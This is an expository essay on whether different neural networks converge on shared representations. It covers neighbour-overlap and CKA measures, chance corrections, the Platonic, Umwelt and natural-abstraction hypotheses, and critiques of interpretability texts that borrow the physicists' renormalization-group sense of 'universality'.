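To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues find each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average over all $n$ inputs,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of neighbours of input $i$ in model $A$.

Take five photographs with captions, and suppose that each model represents them as directions in a plane. The vision model puts the apple at 0°, the orange at 10°, the ball at 25°, the dog at 70° and the wolf at 80°. The language model puts the captions, in the same order, at 0°, 10°, 50°, 60° and 75°. For $k=2$, the neighbours are:

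| Input | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | orange, ball | orange, ball | 1 |
| orange | apple, ball | apple, ball | 1 |
| ball | orange, apple | dog, wolf | 0 |
| dog | wolf, ball | ball, wolf | 1 |
| wolf | dog, ball | dog, ball | 1 |

The score is 0.8. Two unrelated models would average $k/(n-1)=0.5$ here, because each list contains two of the four other inputs. The apple contributes a full point even though the ball is 25° away from it in one model and 50° away in the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the measure compares only which inputs are neighbours, whereas a common kernel would also require equal distances.

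Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models with vision models on Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, though the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

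They also calculated what the shared kernel would be in an idealised world where images and text both record every event without loss. For certain learning methods it is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that events $a$ and $b$ occur together. If each occurs in 10% of observations and both occur together in 3%, this is $\log 3\approx1.1$, while for independent events it is 0. Lossless recording preserves these probabilities, so images and text lead to the same kernel. Real captions lose information, since the word "apple" does not specify red or green. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that models agree only up to the information their inputs share, and they exempt specialised systems, which may do better with shortcuts.

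*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but objects to the appeal to Plato. The shared kernel in this derivation is a statistic about which events occur together in the process that generates the data. Agreement between models on these relations does not show that the models have found a reality behind the relations.

### Correcting for chance

Similarity scores can also rise with model size when nothing is shared. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. One is width. Some measures compare all the similarities in two kernels at once, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 for identical kernels. For a finite sample, unrelated activations are correlated by accident, and a wider layer has more of these accidents to add up. If two layers have $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent activations with variance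 1, the squares of all the covariances between them add up on average to

$$\frac{d_xd_y}{n-1}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, CKA between two unrelated layers of this kind is about 0.09 if each has 100 neurons and about 0.5 if each has 1,000.

The other reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score, which tends to be higher when there are more pairs. If the scores for unrelated layers were independent and Gaussian, the best of 100 pairs would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real advantage of deeper models is smaller.

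Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that each image is paired with a random one. They recalculate the score and repeat this many times to see what scores arise when images and captions are unrelated. They then rescale the original score so that a high percentile of the shuffled scores becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1. If the original analysis picked the best pair of layers, they repeat that search for every shuffle.

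After this correction, the rise in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained significant. This overlap needs little correction because its chance level for $k=10$ and 1,024 inputs is about 0.01. Distances between neighbours did not show the same convergence. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on one overall geometry.

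*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead reports that relations between inputs converge at both local and global scales, but that this convergence weakens at both scales as the comparison requires closer agreement on distances. Both papers report that exact distances converge least. Whether large-scale structure converges depends on how one measures it. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes four studies that applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions.

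### Larger collections of images

Neighbour overlap depends heavily on the number of inputs to choose from. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph are the closest 1%, and they may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama as the collection grew to 15 million captioned images. The overlap score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$.

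With more images available, each model finds closer neighbours, but by different criteria. For a photograph of a car, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model may find a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the decline is not inevitable. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but identical representations would agree at any level of detail.

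When Koepke and colleagues increased $k$ in proportion to the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the score between vision and language stayed stable. The models therefore agree on broad categories. The claim about scale also depends on $k$. In a collection of a million images, stronger language models aligned better with DINOv2 when $k$ covered the nearest 1%, but not when $k$ was 10. Gröger and colleagues also used neighbourhoods of about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived their correction is still fairly coarse.

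Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. The recent models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their alignment with vision models did not increase as the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two language measures that Huh and colleagues had used. The test held the vision model fixed, although the result was the same for all four sizes of DINOv2. It is therefore evidence against the prediction that better language models alone will keep moving closer to vision models, but it does not show what happens if both improve.

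Short captions might explain the gap, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues had found that denser captions increased alignment. Koepke and colleagues extended captions to 500 words, but alignment stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. They then used RSA to compare rankings of distances, as Lan and colleagues did for SAE features. By this measure, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. With CKA, which depends mostly on the few directions with the most variation, it reached 83% to 92%.

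They conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse structure and organise the details differently. The RSA score supports this directly, since it was 0.75 when they kept only the three main directions of each representation and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The results within single categories of object fit less well, because agreement there reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models, which is better than for the ranking of all images together. The decline in large collections is clearer evidence that the models differ in the details.

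### Same neighbours, different features

Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, contrast the Platonic hypothesis with work on "Rosetta neurons", which are neurons in different vision models that respond to the same patterns. The Platonic hypothesis only requires models to agree on how similar inputs are to each other, so their individual neurons need not match.

Two representations with exactly equal kernels would meet the rotation standard described earlier for dictionaries. Neighbour overlap is a much weaker test, and even a perfect score does not guarantee shared features. Suppose 1,000 photographs show 100 kinds of object, ten of each, and two models both group them tightly by kind. For $k=9$, each photograph's neighbours in both models are the other nine of its kind, so the score is 1, compared with 0.009 by chance. One model could still have a feature for the direction an object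 faces, which slightly changes distances within each group, while the other has no such feature.

Conversely, two models can have the same features and a score of 0. For example, suppose both models represent 100 objects that combine ten colours with ten shapes, using the same 20 features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with all their directions perpendicular. The colour features are ten times as strong as the shape features in the first model, and the shape features are ten times as strong as the colour features in the second. For $k=9$, the nearest neighbours of a red cube are the other red objects in the first model and the other cubes in the second. The two lists of neighbours don't overlap for any object, so the score is 0.

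Circuits are even further from what these scores measure. For example, the shallow and deep networks for $x^2$ have identical output kernels for inputs between 0 and 1 but use different neurons and weights.

### Brains and Umwelten

Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner looked for the shared part of a representation rather than scoring the whole. They measured how universal each of hundreds of thousands of dimensions was across vision networks with varied architectures and training tasks. They then compared the networks with human brain activity recorded by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI).

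The networks shared a set of dimensions for representing natural images, and these shared dimensions were the most similar to the brain's. Some of the shared dimensions in later layers seemed to represent the meaning of an image, not only its edges and textures. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

This is good evidence for a shared core. But if fewer than ten dimensions are enough to produce nearly the full similarity, we can learn almost nothing from the score about whether the network's other dimensions have counterparts in the brain.

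*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* offers a different explanation of such agreement. An Umwelt is the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red. According to this hypothesis, systems develop similar representations where they have similar senses, goals, resources and experience. Some systems would then share some representations, but not all systems would approach a single best one.

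Both hypotheses allow for shared representations, so their predictions diverge mainly on how representations differ. If all good representations approach one optimum, the remaining differences should be haphazard errors. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* collects evidence that these differences are systematic. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while most conventionally trained vision networks rely more on texture. Better performance does not always make a network more similar to the brain, and networks rarely capture everything that people's brains have in common.

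The examples from animals challenge the Platonic hypothesis less seriously than the systematic differences between people and networks do. Huh and colleagues do not expect systems with different information to agree fully, and a bee and a person receive different light and need to solve different problems. A defender of the hypothesis could still attribute the differences between people and networks to networks that are too small or too narrowly trained.

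The Umwelt hypothesis has a similar weakness, because it can explain any agreement by shared constraints and any difference by different ones. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which constraints matter and how much alignment they should produce. Its proponents do, however, expect differences to remain even if a bee had more brain capacity and more data, whereas the Platonic hypothesis predicts that differences between general-purpose systems with sufficiently rich data shrink with scale.

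### Any capable learner

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, extends the claim to learners that nobody has built. The hypothesis is that the physical world allows compact summaries that are enough for most predictions, that these summaries correspond to concepts people use, and that a wide variety of capable learners, including networks and brains, will arrive at approximately the same ones.

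Wentworth's mathematical version concerns natural latents. A variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent of two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it approximately meets two conditions. Mediation requires the parts to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known,

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),$$

and redundancy requires that one can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two batches of 10,000 tosses of the same biased coin. Each batch reveals the coin's bias to within about half a percentage point, and for someone who knows the bias, one batch gives no further help in predicting the other. The bias is therefore a natural latent.

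Wentworth's central theorem states that, under certain conditions, one can translate such variables between learners that model the same data in different ways. It does not establish that concepts such as "tree" or "fairness" meet those conditions, or that a trained network uses the variables that do.

Comparisons of existing networks can test only part of the hypothesis. The networks learned from photographs people took and text people wrote. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the sample, but people also designed the instruments that collect this data and chose what to measure. Agreement between the networks could therefore come from their common data rather than the structure of the world. Disagreement is also inconclusive, because the hypothesis is about capable learners with broad experience, and one can always say that a particular network wasn't capable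 enough or its experience wasn't broad enough. A more informative test would be to work out the natural latents of a physical system first, then check whether learners with very different sensors come to represent them.

Another difficulty is that the usefulness of an abstraction depends on scale. Energy, volume and the number of particles summarise a gas well for a learner that has to predict its pressure, but they are of little use to one that has to follow a single molecule. Tying each abstraction to a scale and a kind of prediction can accommodate this, but two capable learners that work at different scales might then have very few abstractions in common.

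## Where interpretability texts join two senses of the word

Several writers have proposed using the renormalization group (RG) to understand trained networks. This brings the physicists' sense of "universality" into a field where the word usually means that similar features recur in different networks. Writers can connect the two senses through a derivation or an explicit analogy. They can also switch from one sense to the other without saying so, which makes evidence for the first seem to support the second.

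In physics, universality means that certain large-scale quantities do not depend on fine detail, whereas feature universality means that the parts themselves recur in different networks. Xenon and a uniaxial magnet have the same exponents even though their parts differ. That difference is why the agreement needs the RG to explain it.

RG universality allows features to vary from one network to the next if they count as fine detail. If they are what remains after the averaging, both kinds of universality could hold at once. A text that joins the two senses therefore has to make clear whether it treats features as fine detail or as what remains.

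### Curve detectors and cat detectors

*Renormalization Redux*, a blog post proposing that interpretability borrow tools from quantum field theory, introduces universality in the physicists' sense. It then describes Roberts and Yaida's approach, in which each layer of a deep network acts as a renormalization group step. According to the post, each layer redescribes the network's features, leaving out low-level ones that have become irrelevant. The post likens this, heuristically, to "curve detectors coarse graining into cat detectors".

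In this analogy, curve detectors are the detail that the RG removes, even though they are Olah and colleagues' main example of a feature that recurs across architectures. If the analogy were exact, networks should agree on their cat detectors and differ in their curve detectors. The AlexNet comparison described earlier suggests the opposite, at least for single units, because good matches were most common in the first layer.

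The comparison also changes the quantity being followed from layer to layer. Roberts and Yaida follow the size of a signal, averaged over all the neurons in a layer with random weights. A cat detector depends on trained weights and on particular curves in a particular arrangement. Averaging the outputs of the curve detectors would measure only how much curvature an image contains.

The word "heuristically" marks this as an analogy, and the post does not use the analogy to argue that features recur. The post also acknowledges that a network has at least three candidates for the RG scale (its width, its depth and some scale in the data) and that their relationship is unclear. A reader who works on field theory commented that the post had not named a regulator, the device that controls the infinite contributions in a calculation.

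Another reader imagined having chemical measurements from every point in a tiger, with the locations scrambled, and asked whether a field theory could go beyond the animal's overall thermodynamics and distinguish its cells and tissues. One of the post's two authors replied with the example of a metal that contains impurities. Physicists can average over the regular lattice and the distant impurities while treating the nearest impurities one by one. A network's behaviour might similarly combine a few distinct circuits with an averaged background of all the others.

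This is a reasonable proposal for interpretability, but it separates the two senses further. Universality would belong to the background, while the circuits researchers want to understand would correspond to the impurities, which differ from one piece of metal to the next.

### A fixed point that does not depend on the data

In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) define an RG step for representations and prove that it has a unique fixed point. They describe a layer by how often each pattern of $n$ features occurs. Each feature is on (1) or off (0), and the features run from coarsest to finest. The step represents what happens when a network of fixed capacity has to cover a broader range of data. It adds a coarse feature at the front, which is on half the time, and drops the finest feature. It also moves a share $\alpha$ of the probability to the pattern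 in which every feature is off, with $\alpha$ chosen to keep the entropy (the average number of bits needed to specify a pattern) constant.

For example, take three features and $\alpha=1/2$. Half the time, the step replaces the current pattern with 000. Otherwise it deletes the last digit and puts a random digit in front, so 100 becomes 010 or 110. Repeating the step leads to the following probabilities, whatever the starting probabilities were.

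| Pattern | Probability |
|---|---|
| 000 | 43/64 |
| 100 | 11/64 |
| 010 and 110 | 3/64 each |
| 001, 101, 011 and 111 | 1/64 each |

This argument derives universality in a sense close to the central limit theorem's. Each entropy has its own fixed point, just as each variance has its own Gaussian, and nothing else needs tuning. The main assumption is that a broader dataset adds a coarse feature independent of all existing ones. Orientale Caputo and colleagues motivate this assumption but do not derive it from how networks learn.

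They then write that convergence to a universal, data-independent distribution "aligns with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis". But the fixed point specifies how often each pattern occurs, while the Platonic hypothesis is about which inputs a network represents as similar.

If a network assigns the patterns in the table to 64 photographs, with 000 for 43 of them, 100 for 11, and so on, its representation is exactly at the fixed point. A second network could use each pattern as often as the first does but distribute the patterns among the photographs at random. Its representation would also be at the fixed point, although different photographs would be alike in the two networks. Two other networks could both assign 000 to the same 32 photographs and 111 to the other 32. The similarities between photographs would then be the same in both networks, but neither representation would be at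 a fixed point.

Orientale Caputo and colleagues write that the fixed point describes how data are organised "irrespective of what the data is about", and they contrast their approach with research that judges abstraction by whether a unit responds to edges or faces. The "shared statistical model of reality" that Huh and colleagues describe, however, depends heavily on what the data are about. The two claims are compatible, but neither is evidence for the other.

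Of the texts considered here, this one comes closest to conflating the two senses of "universality". Its proof does not depend on the Platonic hypothesis, but in their discussion, Orientale Caputo and colleagues take the reported convergence of large networks as a sign that their approach may extend to more complex data. That inference assumes that shared similarities are connected to shared pattern frequencies, and the example with 64 photographs shows that they need not be.

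Their experiments don't establish the connection either. They trained small networks on collections of images that ranged from a single handwritten digit to all digits, letters, items of clothing and, in some cases, natural photographs. The pattern frequencies generally came closer to the prediction as the networks became deeper and the data broader. In one type of network, however, broadening the data at a given depth brought the frequencies closer at first and then moved them away again. Orientale Caputo and colleagues conclude that abstraction needs both depth and breadth. They did not test whether two networks gave similar patterns to the same images, as the Platonic hypothesis would require.

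### What universality would guarantee

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) connect the two senses most directly in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, which proposes a research programme that would use the RG to build interpretability tools. They write that if something like universality held, it could guarantee that a network's effective features and their order of importance do not "change wildly under small changes in data, initialization, or architecture".

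That would be a form of feature universality derived from RG universality, but Greenspan and colleagues present the link as conditional. They add that there is "no fundamental reason" for networks to have the necessary fixed points. They also consider it unclear how close to a fixed point a representation would have to be to belong to its class, and whether it would stay there as training continues.

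Even with the fixed points, guaranteeing stable features would require showing that a new seed or a slightly different dataset moves a network only in irrelevant directions. Universality allows large changes along those directions, such as replacing xenon with a magnet, but it does not cover small changes along relevant ones, such as a slight change in temperature that takes a magnet across its critical point. Greenspan and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that looking for critical regimes could reveal where small changes have amplified effects on a model's behaviour.

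Interpretability researchers most want separation of scales, which is a property of a single network. A network has this property if, once its coarse features are known, disturbances confined to the discarded detail cannot change a chosen behaviour by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. The features do not have to recur across networks. Ten coarse features might determine one network's behaviour to within 1%, and ten entirely different features might do the same for a second network. Someone checking either network could safely ignore the remaining detail.

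Greenspan and colleagues would also stop the flow early. They expect that averaging a network indefinitely would leave only meaningless noise, so they tie the end of the flow to the scale at which one measures task performance or some other behaviour. In a magnet, however, the repeated steps make the members of a class alike, because each step shrinks the differences between them. A flow that stops after a few steps may simplify a network without making it more like any other network.

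They do name one universality class for networks. It contains very wide networks governed by the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel stays effectively fixed during training, and Greenspan and colleagues say these models show no representation learning. Theorists can derive what such networks have in common, but their features are the ones they had before training.

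The same is true of an RG calculation they review, by Jessica Howard and three co-authors. It starts from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network and removes the patterns too weak to learn from the available data. The level of noise in the data is the quantity that flows, changing to account for the removed patterns. The calculation predicts, for many real datasets, how the error falls as the amount of data grows, but does not explain why separate training runs would create the same features.

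Greenspan and colleagues expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence" between physical and AI systems. They do not present universality as an established property of trained networks.

### Three kinds of agreement under one heading

Simon and colleagues use the word more broadly. Their case for a scientific theory of deep learning includes a section on "universal phenomena", which covers three observations. Different architectures often perform about equally well, different kinds of data share statistical properties, and separately trained networks develop similar representations. In a table of parallels with physics, they put "common inductive biases and representations across models" opposite critical phenomena and RG flow. (An inductive bias is a tendency to learn some solutions rather than others.)

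All three observations are claims of sameness, the first about outputs, the second about data and the third about internal structure. Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, provide a striking example of shared outputs. Models with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical images from the same noise. This is much stronger than equal accuracy, because the models agree on individual outputs. But identical outputs do not guarantee shared features, as with the two networks for $x^2$.

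Simon and colleagues suggest that shared statistics in the data could explain why representations agree. For example, word frequencies follow a similar power law in many languages, and images and sounds both have power-law spectra. But this hypothesis about the mechanism needs its own evidence, because two networks could exploit the same statistics through different features.

Simon and colleagues say only that the three observations "roughly" echo universality in physics, and a footnote offers two analogies, the renormalization group (RG) and convergent evolution, in which species facing similar problems evolve similar solutions. The RG explains how systems with different parts can share large-scale behaviour. Convergent evolution explains how similar parts can arise separately, like the camera-type eyes of octopuses and people. It is the closer comparison for recurring features, and it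 does not require a fixed point.

They also argue that if the mechanisms that large models learn are universal, shared behaviour should depend mainly on what the models have in common, and should therefore have a simpler description than any single model. A description does become shorter when it leaves out whatever differs, but the shared part may still be very complicated. Two printings of an encyclopedia have every article in common, and a description of their shared content would be almost as long as either printing. The RG shows that a few numbers are enough to describe the behaviour that magnets share, but the recurrence of features would not show this for networks.

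The derivations that Simon and colleagues cite support shared representations more directly than the comparison with physics does. In networks with random features, similar kernels follow from the law of large numbers. In deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation function, researchers have proved that training itself can make representations converge. These are simplified cases, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the range and extent of convergence in realistic networks are not fully known.

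They also distinguish their project from interpretability. Their theory would be the physics of deep learning and mainly describe aggregate quantities, while interpretability would be its biology. They expect that the physics alone could not answer questions about meaning. The distinction between physics and biology closely matches the one between averaged quantities and recurring parts.

### Criticality and universal computation

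Roig, Muñoz and Morales (2026), in *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations*, combine a term from the physics of phase transitions with one that usually refers to Turing machines. They study reservoir computing, in which a recurrent network with fixed random weights receives a sequence of inputs and training adjusts only the final readout. The state of the network changes according to

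$$x_t=\tanh\!\big(\rho\,W x_{t-1}+\varepsilon\,W^{\text{in}}u_{t-1}\big),$$

where $u$ is the input, $\rho$ sets how strongly the previous state affects the next one, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the input.

Roig and colleagues call a fixed reservoir universal if, for every continuous task on input sequences and every level of accuracy, some polynomial of the reservoir's state performs the task that accurately. This is similar to the universal approximation theorem, except that the network's internal weights stay fixed and only the polynomial depends on the task. Universality here does not mean that the reservoir can run any program, or that different reservoirs share critical exponents.

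Criticality affects whether a reservoir meets the condition for universality, which is that separate neighbourhoods of input sequences must remain separate as reservoir states. If $\rho=0$, the state depends only on the last input, so the sequences (1, 5) and (3, 5) lead to the same state and no readout can distinguish them. If $\rho$ is too large, the dynamics can stretch and fold until unrelated sequences end up in nearby states, or push neurons to their limits, where they barely respond to the input.

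Sugiura and co-authors had proved that this separation is necessary and sufficient for universality in continuous time. Roig and colleagues extended the result to discrete steps, then simulated reservoirs of 2,000 neurons driven by a chaotic time series. Separation was greatest, and errors on the test tasks smallest, when the reservoirs were just on the stable side of the boundary between damping small differences and amplifying them.

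A theorem and a simulation therefore connect criticality to coverage. The connection is inexact because the theorem's condition is either met or not, while the simulation measures a degree of separation for a sample of inputs. But the argument does not depend on an ambiguity in the word "universality."

The paper does not use universality in the physical sense, although it contains a power law. The variances of the reservoir's activity along its main directions fall as $n^{-\mu}$, and $\mu$ changes with $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$. In the best-performing regime, $\mu$ comes close to $1+2/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input data. This is about 1.95 for the time series that Roig and colleagues used. At this value, the representation is as broad as it can be while remaining smooth. Roig and colleagues do not present it as the exponent of a universality class.

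The "optimal representations" are not shared features either, because two reservoirs with different random weights could both be universal and have equally good representations even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

### What would earn the physical term

None of these works claims to have found a universality class of learned features. Someone who wanted to use the term in its physical sense would need to provide the following:

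1. **A defined coarse-graining.** It has to specify what the step averages and how it rescales the result, so that one can repeat it. Physicists rescale the units of measurement. Greenspan and colleagues note that for networks the corresponding principles are "currently unknown".
2. **A flow.** The step has to act on a space that contains all the networks in question, including those with different architectures. Its direction also needs settling, since training can add detail to a representation while the later layers of a network discard it.
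3. **A fixed point with some structure.** With enough averaging, almost any system becomes uniform or random. That kind of agreement would not explain why networks share particular features.
4. **Few relevant directions.** The flow should show which changes to the data, architecture or training put a network in another class, and there should not be many of them.
5. **A predicted exponent or collapse.** One should be able to calculate a number before measuring it, or show that data from different networks fall on one curve after adjusting a few constants.

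The activation-function classes of Roberts and Yaida largely meet this standard, so it is achievable for networks, but these classes concern the size of a signal in a random network. Orientale Caputo and colleagues describe a step, a flow and a fixed point for the frequencies of patterns, but their experiments measure closeness to the fixed point and do not test a predicted exponent.

A suitable prediction for features might be the rate at which differences disappear. In the three-dimensional Ising model, the slowest-shrinking irrelevant difference falls to about 57% of its size each time the block width doubles. If learned features formed a universality class, the mismatch between two networks should likewise shrink by a fixed factor at each step, and that factor should be the same for every architecture in the class.

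An average correlation of 0.7 between the features of two models depends on the measuring tool, so it is not universal in the physics sense. In physics, many different ways of averaging lead to the same large-scale theory, but the share of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that match changes with the size and type of the dictionary.

### Features as the large-scale variables

The best objection to the contrast between discarded and recurring detail is that it wrongly counts features as detail. Neurons and weights might be the fine detail, and features the large-scale variables that remain after averaging. Greenspan and colleagues suggest something similar by listing the main directions of a kernel or the most active SAE features as possible coarse variables.

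In physics, the same property or behavior can appear in systems whose microscopic details differ. Every uniaxial magnet has a magnetization, however its atoms are arranged. Phonons, which are collective vibrations that behave like particles, occur in crystals of very different composition. In the discussion of *Renormalization Redux*, one author gives phonons as an example of what a renormalization group analysis can reveal at a suitable scale. If neural network features are like phonons, they could recur because the details beneath them don't matter, and the two senses of universality would coincide.

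Some of the evidence fits this view. SAE features matched much better between Pythia and Mamba than neurons did. In GPT-2, the features that reappeared when researchers retrained an SAE seemed to be the more important ones. Larger dictionaries also match each other less closely than smaller ones do. In an example from Greenspan and colleagues, a feature for scientists splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger SAE. Smaller dictionaries might then match more closely because their descriptions are coarser.

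But each of these findings has other explanations. A larger dictionary has more features to learn from the same data, which could make its features less reproducible for reasons unrelated to scale. The GPT-2 result compares several SAEs on one model, so it cannot show that important features recur in other models. The result for Pythia and Mamba compares two models but does not show that anything has been averaged away.

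An SAE is an odd kind of coarse-graining because it can increase the number of variables. A magnetization replaces an enormous number of spins with one number, whereas the SAEs for Pythia-160M described earlier had about 43 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. Only a few features are active on any one token, so each description is short. Greenspan and colleagues accept that networks may need high-dimensional descriptions even at large scales, but the more variables a description needs, the less it resembles a universality class with a few relevant directions.

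The reply needs evidence that the features are sufficient as well as recurrent to be convincing. Once the features at one scale are known, the discarded detail should add almost nothing to predictions of the network's behaviour or of its coarser features. Greenspan and colleagues propose testing this by disturbing only the discarded directions and checking that the chosen behaviour stays within its error limit. They also warn about "dangerously irrelevant" features, a term from physics for quantities that shrink under averaging but still affect large-scale behaviour. An average over ordinary inputs could miss such a feature.

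Anyone who gives this reply must also identify the large-scale features. If they are cat detectors, the recurrence of curve detectors needs a separate explanation, but if they are curve detectors, the averaging has to stop before most of the network's computation is done. One could use different variables at each scale, as physicists do, but the theory should then predict how much networks agree at each scale. The simplest prediction is that agreement increases as the description becomes coarser. Comparisons of whole representations partly support this, since vision and language models agree more on broad categories than on details, but the comparison of single units in AlexNet does not, because matches became rarer in the deeper layers.

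Diffusion models might allow a cleaner test. Their noise level provides a natural scale, since adding noise to an image removes fine texture before overall composition. Greenspan and colleagues consider this one of the clearest cases of RG-like behaviour in AI, although they stress that the parallel is not exact. Simon and colleagues report that models with different architectures can produce nearly the same images. Researchers could compare the internal features of two such models at every noise level and check whether the agreement increases with noise at a rate predicted in advance. If the features disagreed at every level while the images still matched, the images would be the shared large-scale quantity, and the features would be part of the detail that can vary.
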